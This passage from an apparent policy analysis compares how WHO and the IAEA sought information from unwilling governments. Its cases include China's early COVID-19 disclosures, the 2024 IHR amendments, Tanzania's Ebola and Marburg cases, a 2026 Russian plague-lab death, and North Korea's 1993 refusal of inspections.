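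Several of the disclosures came after pressure from outside the national government. The first source of pressure was the city's website. According to PBS's *In public, the World Health Organization praised China's early COVID response*, a pivotal moment followed when WHO heard that the Wall Street Journal was about to report the discovery of a new coronavirus. Zhang's publication prompted the government to release its genomes. WHO's quiet requests may still have achieved something, but the recordings contain little evidence that they achieved much before 20 January.

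China rejects the charge of delay. Liu Mingzhu, an official of the National Health Commission, told a press conference in May 2020 that China had shared information continuously and in an "open, transparent and responsible manner". President Xi Jinping made the same claim. China's defenders can also point out that many governments, including the US government, took weeks or months to respond after being warned.

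The defence is fairly strong for the first week. The city told the public four days after a hospital reported its unusual pneumonia cases to a district disease control centre. During SARS, WHO received no official report until nearly three months after the first known case. The defence is much weaker for the genome and the patient data, since the government was ordering laboratories not to publish while it was supposedly sharing information continuously. China had also shown with H7N9 bird flu in 2013 that it could notify WHO the day after its laboratories confirmed a new virus.

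### What the 2021 reviews found

The Panel concluded that Wuhan's doctors had been quick to investigate and that WHO had acted at once when it learned of the outbreak. But it found that information about the cases had come too slowly and that some of the IHR's requirements to share it were too vague. Its main report, quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, described "two worlds operating at very different speeds": digital tools that sift huge amounts of information almost instantly, and the IHR, which require WHO to follow step-by-step rules on confidentiality and verification. The Panel called the IHR a "conservative instrument" that held back rapid action (Phelan and Gostin, 2025, *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*).

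The criticism of vague requirements fits the events in Wuhan better than the criticism of slow procedure. Verification took three days at most, and WHO began telling its partners about the cluster before China answered. After 5 January WHO was free to tell other states what it knew, but it did not know enough, and a shorter procedure would not have given it the patient records.

A separate committee reviewed how the IHR had worked during the pandemic and put more of the blame on states. It found their compliance inadequate, partly because the rules lacked "teeth", according to Health Policy Watch. Its recommendations included more sharing of pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and a mechanism to monitor how states apply the rules, according to Phelan and Gostin.

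In *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, an article in The Lancet, Singh, McNab and colleagues found that both the notification and the confirmation of spread between people could have been quicker. They based their analysis on a chronology that the Panel had compiled, so this is not independent confirmation. Alexandra Phelan, who co-wrote the article, also advised the Panel on international law. The Panel's main report, *COVID-19* (2021), lists Zhong Nanshan as a Panel member, which makes it harder to dismiss the Panel as hostile to China. Even so, its interim criticism of Chinese health authorities had a "rocky reception" in Beijing, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

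### The American proposal of January 2022

On 20 January 2022, WHO sent all States Parties amendments proposed by the United States. The text, in WHO's *Proposal for amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022), would have changed 13 articles. Fletcher's *United States Fast Tracks Proposal to Change WHO Rules* (2022) quotes Loyce Pace, the American health official responsible for global affairs, as saying that close to 50 states had signed on to the approach. The table compares the proposal's main points with the older rules and the text that states eventually adopted.

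| Point | Rules in force in 2020 | American proposal | Text adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's verification request | No time limit | Within 24 hours of receiving a report | No time limit |
| Duty to consult the state before acting on an unofficial report | Yes | No | Yes |
| WHO's offer of help | No time limit | Within 24 hours | "Upon receiving" the information |
| State's answer to the offer | No time limit | Within 48 hours, after which silence counts as refusal | No time limit |
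| Telling other states after a refusal, if the risk justifies it | WHO "may" | WHO "shall", immediately | WHO "should" |
| Before WHO releases information | It consults the state | It informs the state | It consults the state |
| Genetic sequences | No mention | State sends them where possible | No mention |

The United States seems to have wanted to delete WHO's duty to consult the state and seek verification before acting. It listed Article 9 among the articles it would change but added no words to it, so the change must have been a deletion. WHO's *Reference document*, which sets the proposals beside the comments of the Review Committee on the amendments, describes only one change to the paragraph containing that duty, which is to remove it. Under the proposed Article 10, WHO would still have had to request verification within 24 hours, but it could have acted while it waited for the reply.

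These deadlines would have changed little in Wuhan. WHO heard of the cluster on 31 December and sent its request on 1 January, roughly on time under the American text. It would have had to offer help by 1 January instead of 2 January. If China had not accepted by 3 January, WHO would have had to tell other states at once. The alert would have reached them about two days earlier than it did, and would have described 44 cases, with no deaths and no evidence about contagion. The clause on genetic sequences might have made more difference, but its qualifier "where possible" would have left China some room for excuses.

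The deadlines would matter more when WHO has good information from other sources and the government stalls. In Maravia, the invented country with the river port, the ministry could not have put off WHO's offer indefinitely, and WHO would have had to alert the neighbouring ports once it judged the risk serious enough.

### The objections

Fletcher expected Russia, China and other authoritarian governments to resist stronger compliance rules as an infringement of their sovereignty. A former WHO official told her that the "draconian" timetable would meet resistance, but welcomed its purpose. Other governments were also concerned about sovereignty. Phelan and Gostin write that governments knew how important early information was but still "zealously defended" their sovereignty against new binding duties.

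Some criticism came from advocates for poorer countries. Ramakrishnan, writing for the Third World Network in December 2021, objected to an earlier American draft that already contained the changes to Article 11. Ramakrishnan argued that if WHO only had to inform a state before releasing information, the state would lose its chance to object, and WHO would lose a useful way to check conditions on the ground. The draft also did not specify who within WHO could decide that other states needed the information, so almost any official might claim the power.

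Article 11 now forbids WHO to share certain information "unless otherwise agreed" with the state that supplied it, so the state can consent to an early release. The American draft turned this ban into a duty to share but kept the exception. Ramakrishnan also noticed that a state could then have tried to get WHO to agree to withhold the information, and he expected powerful countries to benefit most.

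Ramakrishnan's most practical objection was that each faster or lower-level alert could set off more travel bans. After South Africa identified and reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, other countries quickly restricted travel from the region. This is a serious difficulty for the American approach, which made other states more likely to hear of an outbreak but did not reduce the harm to a government that reported one. Phelan and Gostin, who support more openness, also count travel bans as a reason for governments to delay reporting.

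The Review Committee on the amendments objected mainly to the 24- and 48-hour deadlines, which it thought unrealistic because a government may need approval at several levels, or from several ministries and provinces, before it accepts foreign help. WHO would also have had to offer help within a day for every possible emergency, including many that the country could handle alone. The committee also wanted to keep verification, which it regarded as a technical process, separate from "take it or leave it" offers of help.

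The point about approvals is fair, but the consequence of missing the deadline was mild. WHO would have shared information with other states, and only if the risk justified it. Whether that counts as a punishment depends on how those states respond. The government that stalled loses little if they prepare their hospitals, but a lot if they close their borders.

The recordings from January 2020 partly support the American case for replacing "consult" with "inform". According to FOX 13 Seattle, China wanted to approve information before WHO passed it to other countries. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, told colleagues that this would be incompatible with WHO's responsibilities. The existing article does not give states a veto, but a duty to consult makes it easier for a government to ask for one.

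### What states adopted in 2024

In May 2022, the Health Assembly accepted only a small part of the American package. It cut the time before future amendments take effect from 24 months to 12, and the time states have to reject them from 18 months to 10. Other governments then sent in their own proposals. Phelan and Gostin count more than 300 amendments, which the Review Committee, including Gostin, examined in four months. Many poorer states wanted money and fair access to vaccines and medicines in return for stricter duties. The talks nearly collapsed, but the Assembly adopted a compromise on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting.

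The compromise left Article 9 unchanged. The main change to verification is in Article 10.4, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces. If a state does not accept WHO's offer of help and the size of the risk justifies it, WHO "should" tell other states what it knows about the event. The earlier wording was "may". Phelan and Gostin read the new wording as active encouragement to share. A Director-General can now cite the recommendation to a government that objects to an alert, but still breaks no rule by staying silent.

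The new wording would have made no difference in Wuhan, because WHO did tell other states what it had. A change to Annex 2, the questionnaire states use to decide whether to notify WHO, is more relevant to the events of December 2019. States must now use the questionnaire to assess any cluster of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. Phelan and Gostin point out that the old rules would probably have required this anyway, but an official facing a similar outbreak would now find the situation described in the text.

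States also rejected a US proposal for an intermediate alert, which WHO's Emergency Committee could have used while evidence was still limited. When the committee split evenly on 23 January 2020, several members complained that they could choose only between a PHEIC and nothing. The only new level in the 2024 text is a higher one, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems.

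Since September 2025 these amendments have bound most States Parties, but not the United States, which rejected them after having started the reform.

The new States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the IHR also reflects the compromise. The United States had proposed a compliance committee with six government experts from each WHO region. It could have considered any relevant information, consulted charities or members of the public, and gathered information inside a country with that country's consent. It would have reported concerns about non-compliance to the Health Assembly each year. In effect, the proposal would have extended the use of unofficial reports from outbreaks to governments' conduct.

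The committee that states accepted consists of the States Parties themselves, including any that fail to comply, and offers guidance without penalties. Phelan and Gostin still regard it as a step forward, since the IHR had never had any mechanism to promote compliance. The committee may help a Focal Point that replies late because it has too few staff, but it would do little to deter a government from withholding patient records on purpose.

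## When WHO made its questions public: Tanzania 2019 and 2025, China 2023

In September 2019, WHO published a list of the information Tanzania would not give it about a suspected Ebola case. Tanzania had denied the case, and WHO could neither penalise the government nor examine the patients. It could only make public its questions and Tanzania's answers. WHO used publicity again with China in 2023, Tanzania in 2025 and Russia in October 2026, and the three governments reacted very differently.

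### Tanzania, September 2019

On 8 September 2019 a woman in her mid-thirties died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, with symptoms like those of Ebola. Campbell reports in *International Health Officials and Tanzania Clash Over Potential Ebola Case* that health officials conducted an autopsy and ruled out Ebola as the cause. Tanzania had never confirmed a case of Ebola, but the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo was in the middle of an epidemic that WHO had declared a PHEIC in July.

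*WHO DON : Cases of Undiagnosed Febrile Illness* (2019) reproduces the notice WHO issued on 21 September, an unusually complete public record of a verification. WHO learned of the death from unofficial reports on 10 September and immediately asked the National Focal Point to verify it. On 11 September it heard, again unofficially, that Tanzania's national laboratory had found Ebola in the woman's sample. WHO named nobody, but it could do little to disguise the source, because only the laboratory's staff and the people they told could have known the result. Unofficial sources also described two other suspected patients, one of whom later tested negative.

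WHO (2019) first mentioned the matter publicly on 12 September, in a short statement about a "rumour" of a death from an unknown illness. It was also sending a technical team, which could strengthen WHO's country office but could join the investigation only if the government asked. WHO rated the risk as very high for Tanzania and high for the region, and shared its concerns with other states on the Event Information Site.

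Tanzania officially answered on 14 September, three days after the deadline. Two suspected patients had tested negative at the national laboratory, but the answer gave no other diagnosis. On 16 September WHO learned that Tanzania was not considering a second test at one of WHO's partner laboratories. When unofficial reports on 19 September described a sick contact of the dead woman, WHO sent another formal request. The Focal Point replied on time, the same day, that the country had no Ebola case and no suspected case in any hospital, but it gave no more medical information than the first answer had.

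Two days later WHO published the whole sequence. Its notice lists the information WHO still lacked, including the patients' clinical details and the results of any tests for other diseases. WHO did not claim that Tanzania had Ebola, and it advised other countries against restricting travel or trade. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called such a statement "obviously quite unusual for WHO" in remarks that KFF reprinted.

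The leaked result could have been real and the official denial sincere, since a first test can be wrong. A second laboratory could have settled the matter, and WHO recommends a second test particularly to countries that do not test for Ebola routinely. Refusing one was therefore the most suspicious thing Tanzania did. But a government can also refuse because it resents the suggestion that its laboratory is not good enough, and Tanzania had a lot to lose from weeks of uncertainty. BioPharma-Reporter's *Ebola situation escalates in Africa, WHO seeks Tanzania possible case details* (2019) cites an estimate that travel into the country was 17.5 per cent of its gross domestic product.

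Other governments had already tried to persuade Tanzania. The US health secretary, Alex Azar, had called on it to comply with the IHR "immediately", according to Arkansas Online's *WHO rebukes Tanzania's Ebola opacity* (2019). CIDRAP's *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases* reports that the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met health officials there on 17 September.

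On 24 September the deputy foreign minister summoned WHO's representative, Tigest Ketsela Mengestu, to protest against the notice. SABC News quotes a government spokesman as saying that WHO agreed at the meeting to "strictly follow guidelines" when it wanted more information. If Mengestu did promise this, she gave up little, because WHO had already been sending its questions through the official channel. But the ministry also released a statement in which, according to The Citizen's *WHO denies reporting Ebola case in Tanzania*, she said WHO had no evidence of an Ebola outbreak in the country. This was consistent with the notice, in which WHO complained of missing evidence, but in a ministry press release it sounded as if WHO had ruled out an outbreak.

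WHO did not get the patient data. On the day of the summons it still lacked the information it needed, according to UN News' *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case*. Later that week the health ministry's top civil servant would not name the illness in an interview for The EastAfrican's *Tanzania fights Ebola case claims as WHO demands test results* (2019). The travel-risk firm International SOS's log, *WHO investigating cases of an unknown illness* (2019), has no new information by 2 October. Travellers and doctors abroad did learn from the public notice that the question was open, but foreign governments already knew this from WHO's confidential notices.

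### China, November 2023: clearing up a false alarm

On 13 November 2023 China's National Health Commission told a press conference that respiratory illness was increasing, and blamed the end of COVID-19 restrictions and several familiar infections, including influenza and mycoplasma, a common cause of pneumonia in children. Eight days later news outlets and the email list ProMED reported clusters of undiagnosed pneumonia in children in northern China. AusDoc's *‘Nothing unusual or novel’* places the clusters in children's hospitals in Beijing and Liaoning province.

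On 22 November 2023, WHO sent China a request under the IHR and announced it publicly the same day (WHO, 2023). WHO attributed the reports of clusters to ProMED and the media, and said it did not know whether the clusters were a separate event or part of the increase that China had already described.

On 23 November, China supplied the data and said it had found no unusual or new pathogen, according to MBDS's *China supplies data to WHO about clusters of respiratory illness* (2023). It had given much the same assurance at a press conference ten days earlier, but that had not stopped the rumours. This time it answered specific questions and provided data, and WHO passed the assurance on.

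WHO also asked better questions in 2023 than in December 2002, when it asked only about influenza. It requested laboratory results from the reported clusters, recent trends in four known infections, and information on how hospitals were coping. A government could not easily satisfy that whole request with a true statement about a disease that was not causing the outbreak.

WHO could partly check the reply. It was in contact with doctors and scientists in China through existing partnerships, and according to *WHO responds to upsurge of respiratory illness in China* (2023) it had followed Chinese surveillance data since mid-October. These sources were all in China and so not fully independent of the government, but an invented answer would still have had to match weeks of earlier data and what clinicians were telling their foreign colleagues.

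China answered faster and more fully in 2023 than in January 2020, when WHO asked privately and waited two days for a reply. Publicity may not be the reason, because the IHR require a reply within a day whether or not WHO announces the question, and in 2023 China had reassuring news to give. The case shows that a public question can help a government with nothing to hide, but it is weak evidence about what China would have done with bad news.

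The episode did little harm to either side. China faced a few days of headlines recalling SARS and COVID-19, and WHO risked causing alarm over ordinary winter infections. Irish Examiner's *No unusual diseases, says China after WHO highlights rise in respiratory illness* (2023) reports that outside scientists had doubted from the start that a new global outbreak was under way. If WHO announced every such inquiry, people would presumably start to ignore the announcements.

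WHO can also make only the answer public. In spring 2025, after reports of patients in Russia coughing up blood, it asked the Russian authorities for data. The head of its Moscow office then told the state news agency TASS that laboratory tests had traced the cases to mycoplasma, according to Xinhua's *WHO official dismisses rumors about new virus in Russia* (2025). This spares a government from being publicly linked to an unanswered question, but outsiders can't see what WHO asked or whether the reply covered it.

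### Tanzania, January 2025

On 10 January 2025, WHO received what it called reliable reports from sources in Tanzania of suspected Marburg virus disease, a close relative of Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. By the next day, nine suspected cases had been reported, eight of them fatal. WHO told other states in confidence on 13 January and published a notice on 14 January, when the national laboratory's results had not yet been officially confirmed (WHO, 2025).

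So WHO published a suspicion. In Guinea in 2014, by contrast, the government had announced only confirmed Ebola cases, and WHO had not publicly objected. Publishing was a considerable risk, because if every test in Kagera had been negative, Tanzania could have blamed WHO for frightening away visitors over nine patients with some other illness. But WHO had reasons to take the reports seriously. Health workers were among the suspected cases, Kagera had had a Marburg outbreak in 2023, and the region is a transit hub for Rwanda, Uganda, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

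The health ministry denied that there was an outbreak. WHO's *Tanzania confirms outbreak of Marburg virus disease* (2025) reports that President Samia Suluhu Hassan confirmed one on 20 January, alongside WHO's Director-General in the capital, Dodoma. A mobile laboratory in Kagera had found the virus in one patient, and a laboratory in Dar es Salaam had confirmed the result. Tests on 25 other suspected patients were negative, so the ministry may have believed its denial.

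The confirmation came six days after the public notice and ten days after WHO first heard of the cases. Publicity may have shortened that interval, but according to the notice, national teams were already investigating in Kagera and tracing contacts, so a positive result might have emerged anyway. The notice mentions neither a verification request nor a reply from the Focal Point, so it is unclear whether Tanzania met the 24-hour deadline.

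The outbreak stayed small. WHO (2025) reported in February that 90 further suspected cases had tested negative and that all 281 known contacts had completed 21 days of monitoring. Admitting the outbreak seems to have harmed Tanzania much less than an uncontrolled one could have. WHO had again advised against travel and trade restrictions, though it cannot stop tourists from cancelling.

### A death at a plague laboratory, October 2026

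A 27-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia went into hospital with severe pneumonia on 29 September 2026 and died on 2 October. Media reports suggested that a laboratory accident had infected her with pneumonic plague, which spreads from person to person. WHO read these reports the day she died and sent Russia a verification request the next day, a Saturday.

Accounts differ on when Russia replied. ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026) gives Monday 5 October, and Geo News' *WHO chief urges transparency amid Russia plague reports* (2026), an AFP report, gives Tuesday. Cullinan's *WHO Asks Russia For More Information About Death Of Plague Unit Employee* (2026) gives Wednesday, which must be wrong, because The Irish Times' *What do we know about death of anti-plague researcher in Siberia* (2026) had already reported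 the reply on Tuesday. Even a Monday reply would almost certainly have missed the deadline.

The reply was that no case of plague had recently occurred in the region and that about 200 of the woman's contacts were in quarantine. Both statements may have been true, but together they raised an obvious question. Maria Van Kerkhove, who had been WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, asked it at a press briefing on 7 October: if the woman did not die of plague, how did she die? WHO also wanted to know which tests the laboratories had run and which pathogen had prompted the quarantine. (Quarantine does not prove that officials knew of a dangerous germ. They might well isolate the contacts of a plague researcher as a precaution.)

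Russia had reasons unrelated to tourism to dislike these questions. Its anti-plague institutes have helped prevent outbreaks, but they also supported the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to a biodefence expert in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026). Asking what staff were doing with their pathogens comes close to asking about military secrets. The United States also made its own formal complaint to Russia (ABC News, *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death*, 2026), which may have made it easier for Moscow to treat a medical question as a political one.

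WHO had almost no information of its own. "I know what you know from the media," Van Kerkhove told a reporter who asked about an accident. Tedros, WHO's Director-General, had also publicly asked about a second employee with pneumonia. According to the Associated Press report *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (ABC News, 2026), WHO traced this second case to a British tabloid and a Serbian one, which cited unspecified reports in Russia. Russia denied that the case existed. Article 9 does not bar tabloids as sources, and a private inquiry about the story would have done no harm. By repeating the story in public, WHO lent its authority to a poorly sourced rumour and gave Russia a claim that was easy to deny.

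On 10 October WHO published a fuller notice, *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026). By then Russia had told WHO that the patient and all her contacts had tested negative for a range of dangerous germs, that the contacts had stayed well and that there had been no accident. The Associated Press reported more than 5,500 tests. WHO found no evidence of continuing spread, but it still had no diagnosis for the woman who died. Doctors often fail to identify the cause of a pneumonia, so the lack of a diagnosis does not prove concealment.

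Russia therefore gave WHO more detail after the public appeal than it had before. Some of that information would have arrived anyway, as laboratories finished their work and the contacts reached the end of the period in which they might have fallen ill. WHO also cannot remove the remaining doubt, because all its results come from the government it was questioning.

| | Tanzania 2019 | China 2023 | Tanzania 2025 | Russia 2026 |
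|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the first report | Unnamed unofficial sources | Media and ProMED | Unnamed sources in the country | Media |
| First official answer | After 4 days | After about 1 day | Date of request not public; outbreak confirmed 10 days after the first report | After 2 or 3 days |
| What WHO could check | A leaked test result, but no samples | Contacts with doctors; earlier surveillance data | Reports from people in the country | Almost nothing |
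| Cost to the state | Fear of Ebola in a country that depends on tourism | A few days of alarm | A public reversal | Suspicion of a laboratory accident; an American complaint |
| Cost to WHO | A summons for its representative | Risk of needless alarm | A public contradiction by the ministry | Embarrassment over a rumoured second case |

### Why a government answers when nothing compels it

When WHO asks a government a question privately, only WHO notices if the government doesn't answer. Once WHO publishes the question, airlines, investors, neighbouring governments and the country's own citizens can also draw conclusions from the silence. They may overreact, so a government that can reassure them has good reason to do so quickly.

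An invented example shows how much outsiders can infer from a government's silence. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a dangerous outbreak. Suppose also that a government with nothing to hide gives a full answer within a day 90 per cent of the time, and a government with an outbreak to hide does so 30 per cent of the time. If a full answer arrives within a day, the chance of an outbreak falls to about 8 per cent. If it does not, the chance rises to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08), or about 64 per cent. A government with nothing to hide can avoid that suspicion by sending its data.

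The pressure is much weaker if governments with no outbreak are often slow to reply. If they give a full answer only half the time, silence raises an outsider's estimate of the chance of an outbreak from 20 per cent to just 26 per cent. This assumption is closer to real conditions, since states often miss the 24-hour limit. Outsiders therefore learn little from a late reply. They learn more from a refusal to let a second laboratory test a sample, because a government that trusts its own negative result has less to fear from another test.

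Publicity also reduces what a government can gain by concealing an outbreak. Until the notice of January 2025, Tanzania's government might have hoped to contain the Marburg cases before anyone abroad heard of them. Once the news was out, a denial could at best limit the damage.

WHO can add to this pressure by offering something in return for an answer. In November 2023 its statement that China had found nothing new helped China more than another Chinese press conference would have. WHO can also advise against travel restrictions, as it did in both Tanzanian cases, so that a country has less to lose by admitting an outbreak. Both incentives depend on WHO's reputation for careful statements, because a government has little reason to seek WHO's endorsement if WHO is known for repeating tabloid stories.

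### When a public question hardens a denial

A government that has publicly denied something finds it harder to answer questions about it later. By 21 September 2019, Tanzania had twice told WHO that it had no Ebola. New clinical details might have contradicted those replies, and even details that supported them would have looked like giving in to a foreign agency. In November 2023, China had not denied anything, so it did not lose face by sending data.

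A government can still reverse an earlier denial, as Tanzania did in January 2025. The country had a different president by then, which may explain much of the change, but WHO also took a different approach. In its 2019 notice, WHO listed requests the government had not met, and it most wanted a foreign check on a Tanzanian laboratory. In the 2025 notice, it described the work of the national response teams and did not complain about missing information. On 17 January WHO publicly emphasised its support for the government's investigation, in a statement carried by Creamer Media's *WHO support for Tanzania’s response to suspected Marburg virus disease outbreak* (2025). The positive result came from Tanzania's own laboratories. The president could announce it as a new finding, with the head of WHO beside her, without having to say that her ministry had been wrong.

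WHO could not have expected the gentler manner to produce the same result in 2019. It had spent eleven days asking privately before it published its complaint, and its first public statement, on 12 September, was mild. It spoke bluntly only after the polite approach had failed, so some of the difference in tone between the two notices reflects how the government had already behaved.

The evidence available to outsiders matters at least as much as tone. In Beijing in 2003, a surgeon had named a hospital and given a patient count, and WHO's staff were in the city to follow up. In Dar es Salaam, WHO had only a second-hand account of one test, and the government held the samples. Even after WHO made its questions public, the government could keep denying Ebola as long as nobody else fell visibly ill.

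## The nuclear inspectorate's questions to North Korea, 1992–1993

In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had samples that its own staff had taken inside North Korea, a kind of evidence WHO lacked in Dar es Salaam in 2019. The samples did not match what North Korea had declared about its plutonium. The agency then asked to see two sites that North Korea called military, and within weeks North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty that required the inspections. Outbreaks are seldom military secrets, but some AI incidents might be, and governments may respond very differently to questions about military secrets.

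### Two gloves that did not match

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in December 1985. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must sign a "safeguards agreement" that lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. North Korea's agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May the country sent the agency an initial report listing its nuclear material and installations. North Korea said its technicians had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, at an unfinished plant in the Nyongbyon nuclear centre.

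A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Workers dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, which leaves a large volume of radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) in the plutonium and the waste depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from one batch should therefore match each other and the reactor's records.

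Inspectors sampled both, and from July 1992 the results showed that the plutonium and the waste did not match. The mismatch indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown to inspectors. The analyses also suggested that it had separated plutonium several times rather than once. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match" when he briefed the UN Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA, 1993). The analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or to kilograms, and a bomb takes several kilograms.

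Blix also told the Council that mistakes in such declarations are common and that closer investigation usually clears them up. The agency spent about seven months asking North Korea for explanations before it made a formal demand.

### A hidden floor and a planted hillside

A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the agency had a better chance of finding the waste than the plutonium. The United States gave the agency satellite pictures of two places at Nyongbyon that looked like waste stores and did not appear in North Korea's initial report.

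One site was a building near the plutonium plant. Two agency officials had visited it in September 1992 and seen some military equipment inside. Their hosts said it had one storey, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. The other site had the layout of a waste store that the agency knew from Iraq. Pictures taken that autumn showed that somebody had erased the road to it and planted trees, and was covering it with earth.

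Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, North Korean officials replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", but they did not refuse until January 1993. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives their two reasons: the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and the agency had used information from a third party. On 9 February Blix formally requested a "special inspection", which the agency had never before demanded at an undeclared site.

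### The legal basis for special inspections

Under the safeguards agreement, inspectors make ad hoc inspections to check the state's initial report and routine inspections at declared facilities. Article 73 also allows special inspections, which can give inspectors access to more information and other places. The agency may make one, without first proving a violation, if it considers the information the state has provided, including its explanations, "not adequate" for the agency to do its job.

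Until 1991 the agency had mostly checked the material that states declared. Then it discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. In February 1992 its 35-state Board of Governors reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared places, according to a British government answer in the UK parliamentary record (Hansard, 1992). This was a year before the board applied the principle to North Korea, and before North Korea's agreement took effect.

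The right has limits, and inspectors cannot force their way in at any stage. Under Article 77 the agency must consult the state and obtain the extra access "in agreement with" it. If they disagree, the matter can go to arbitration, unless the board decides that action is "essential and urgent", in which case it can call on the state to act without delay. If the board finds that the state has not complied, the agency's statute requires it to report this to the Security Council. The state may also reject individual inspectors, under the model agreement in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

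The board met in closed session in late February 1993 and looked at the pictures. On 25 February it called access to the two sites "essential and urgent", without a vote, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea announced on 12 March, 15 days after the resolution, that it would leave the NPT. It blamed the resolution and the resumption of Team Spirit, a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces that it regarded as a rehearsal for nuclear war. It also alleged that the United States had "fabricated" the intelligence. It argued that giving in would legitimise American spying and that the United States would then demand access to one military site after another. It also complained that the agency had ignored North Korea's demand for an inspection of American bases in South Korea.

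The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, so the safeguards agreement still applied. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance with the agreement and reported this to the Security Council. A week later, according to the IAEA's account to its members that autumn, Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets at the two sites. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty.

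North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, Western governments considered North Korea still bound by the treaty, while North Korea maintained that it had left and had only paused the effect of leaving in order to talk to the United States. In January 1994 North Korea was still refusing to open the two sites, the British government told Parliament, although the agency was discussing routine inspections of the declared sites (Hansard, 1994).

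An American deal with North Korea in October 1994 froze the plutonium programme and put off the disputed inspections for years. The deal collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again. The board adopted another resolution that February by 31 votes to none, with two abstentions, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

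### Did the questions expose a violation or drive a state out?

The agency's inspectors found a discrepancy that no satellite could have seen, and North Korea could not explain it in months of talks. The board based its finding only on North Korea's refusal of access, which left the agency unable to rule out a diversion of material. Nobody had proved that North Korea was building a bomb. But the agency's questions can still be read as exposing a violation, because the trees planted on the waste site are hard to explain innocently, and the later bomb test makes an innocent explanation even less plausible.

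On the other reading, an agency without enforcement powers showed North Korea that it could refuse requests, leave and be rewarded with American negotiations. The timing supports this, and North Korea named the resolution as a reason for leaving. But it had other grievances, and it stopped the withdrawal a day before it took effect, once it was talking to Washington. It seems more likely that North Korea was bargaining than that the agency had driven it out. A government with undeclared plutonium also had a motive to leave eventually, however tactfully the agency asked its questions.

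The agency could hardly have stayed silent, because it had a duty to check whether North Korea's initial report was correct and complete. Silence would have left other states relying on a declaration that the agency's own samples contradicted. Speaking up did set back the agency's work, because North Korea also stopped admitting inspection teams in March 1993, and the agency lost some of its knowledge of the plutonium that North Korea had declared.

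### What the 1997 Additional Protocol added

Special inspections had proved a dramatic measure, and the IAEA needed a way to ask awkward questions before a dispute became a crisis. The agency told its members in 1995 that the cases of Iraq and North Korea had made it "imperative" to update safeguards. Its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to safeguards agreements, in May 1997.

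The protocol requires states to declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, and exports of specialised equipment. The agency can ask for clarification of any of this, so it has more statements to compare with one another and with outside evidence.

A mismatch can then lead to a visit. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), the version for EU states without nuclear weapons, shows the steps:

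1. The agency puts the question or inconsistency to the state and gives it a chance to explain. It may ask for access first only if delay would defeat the purpose.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, it gives at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with reasons. Two hours can be enough for a building on a site where inspectors are already working.
3. At a place the state has not declared, inspectors take environmental samples, such as dust or soil. If the samples leave the question open, they may look around and use radiation detectors.

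The agency must give the state a chance to explain before drawing any conclusion. But the agreements set no notice period for special inspections, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1992). They required only consultation, which in North Korea's case had gone on for months.

A state that is "unable" to open an undeclared place need not do so, but it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at nearby places or by other means. The military might, for example, offer soil samples from outside a site's fence, which would be of little use if the evidence were in a cellar. Joining the protocol is also voluntary. The IAEA's *Broader Information Broader Access Broader Conclusion* lists 141 states with a protocol in force in March 2023, and North Korea has never had one.

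### Evidence from a hostile state

North Korea's complaint about American intelligence deserves an answer even if its nuclear declaration was false. A rival state can forge evidence, or pass on true evidence about its enemies and withhold evidence about its friends. Blix had acknowledged the risk of ulterior motives to the board in December 1991. He thought refusing all outside information would be a worse mistake, since inspectors could not search a whole country blindly.

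The agency doubted North Korea's declaration because of its own laboratory results, and it used the American pictures only to decide where to look next. It also dropped one lead in September 1992, after its officials visited another suspected waste site and concluded that it was not nuclear. Sampling the remaining two sites would have tested the pictures as well as the declaration. If the pictures were fake, North Korea could have proved it by letting inspectors dig, although that would have meant showing foreigners a site it said was military.

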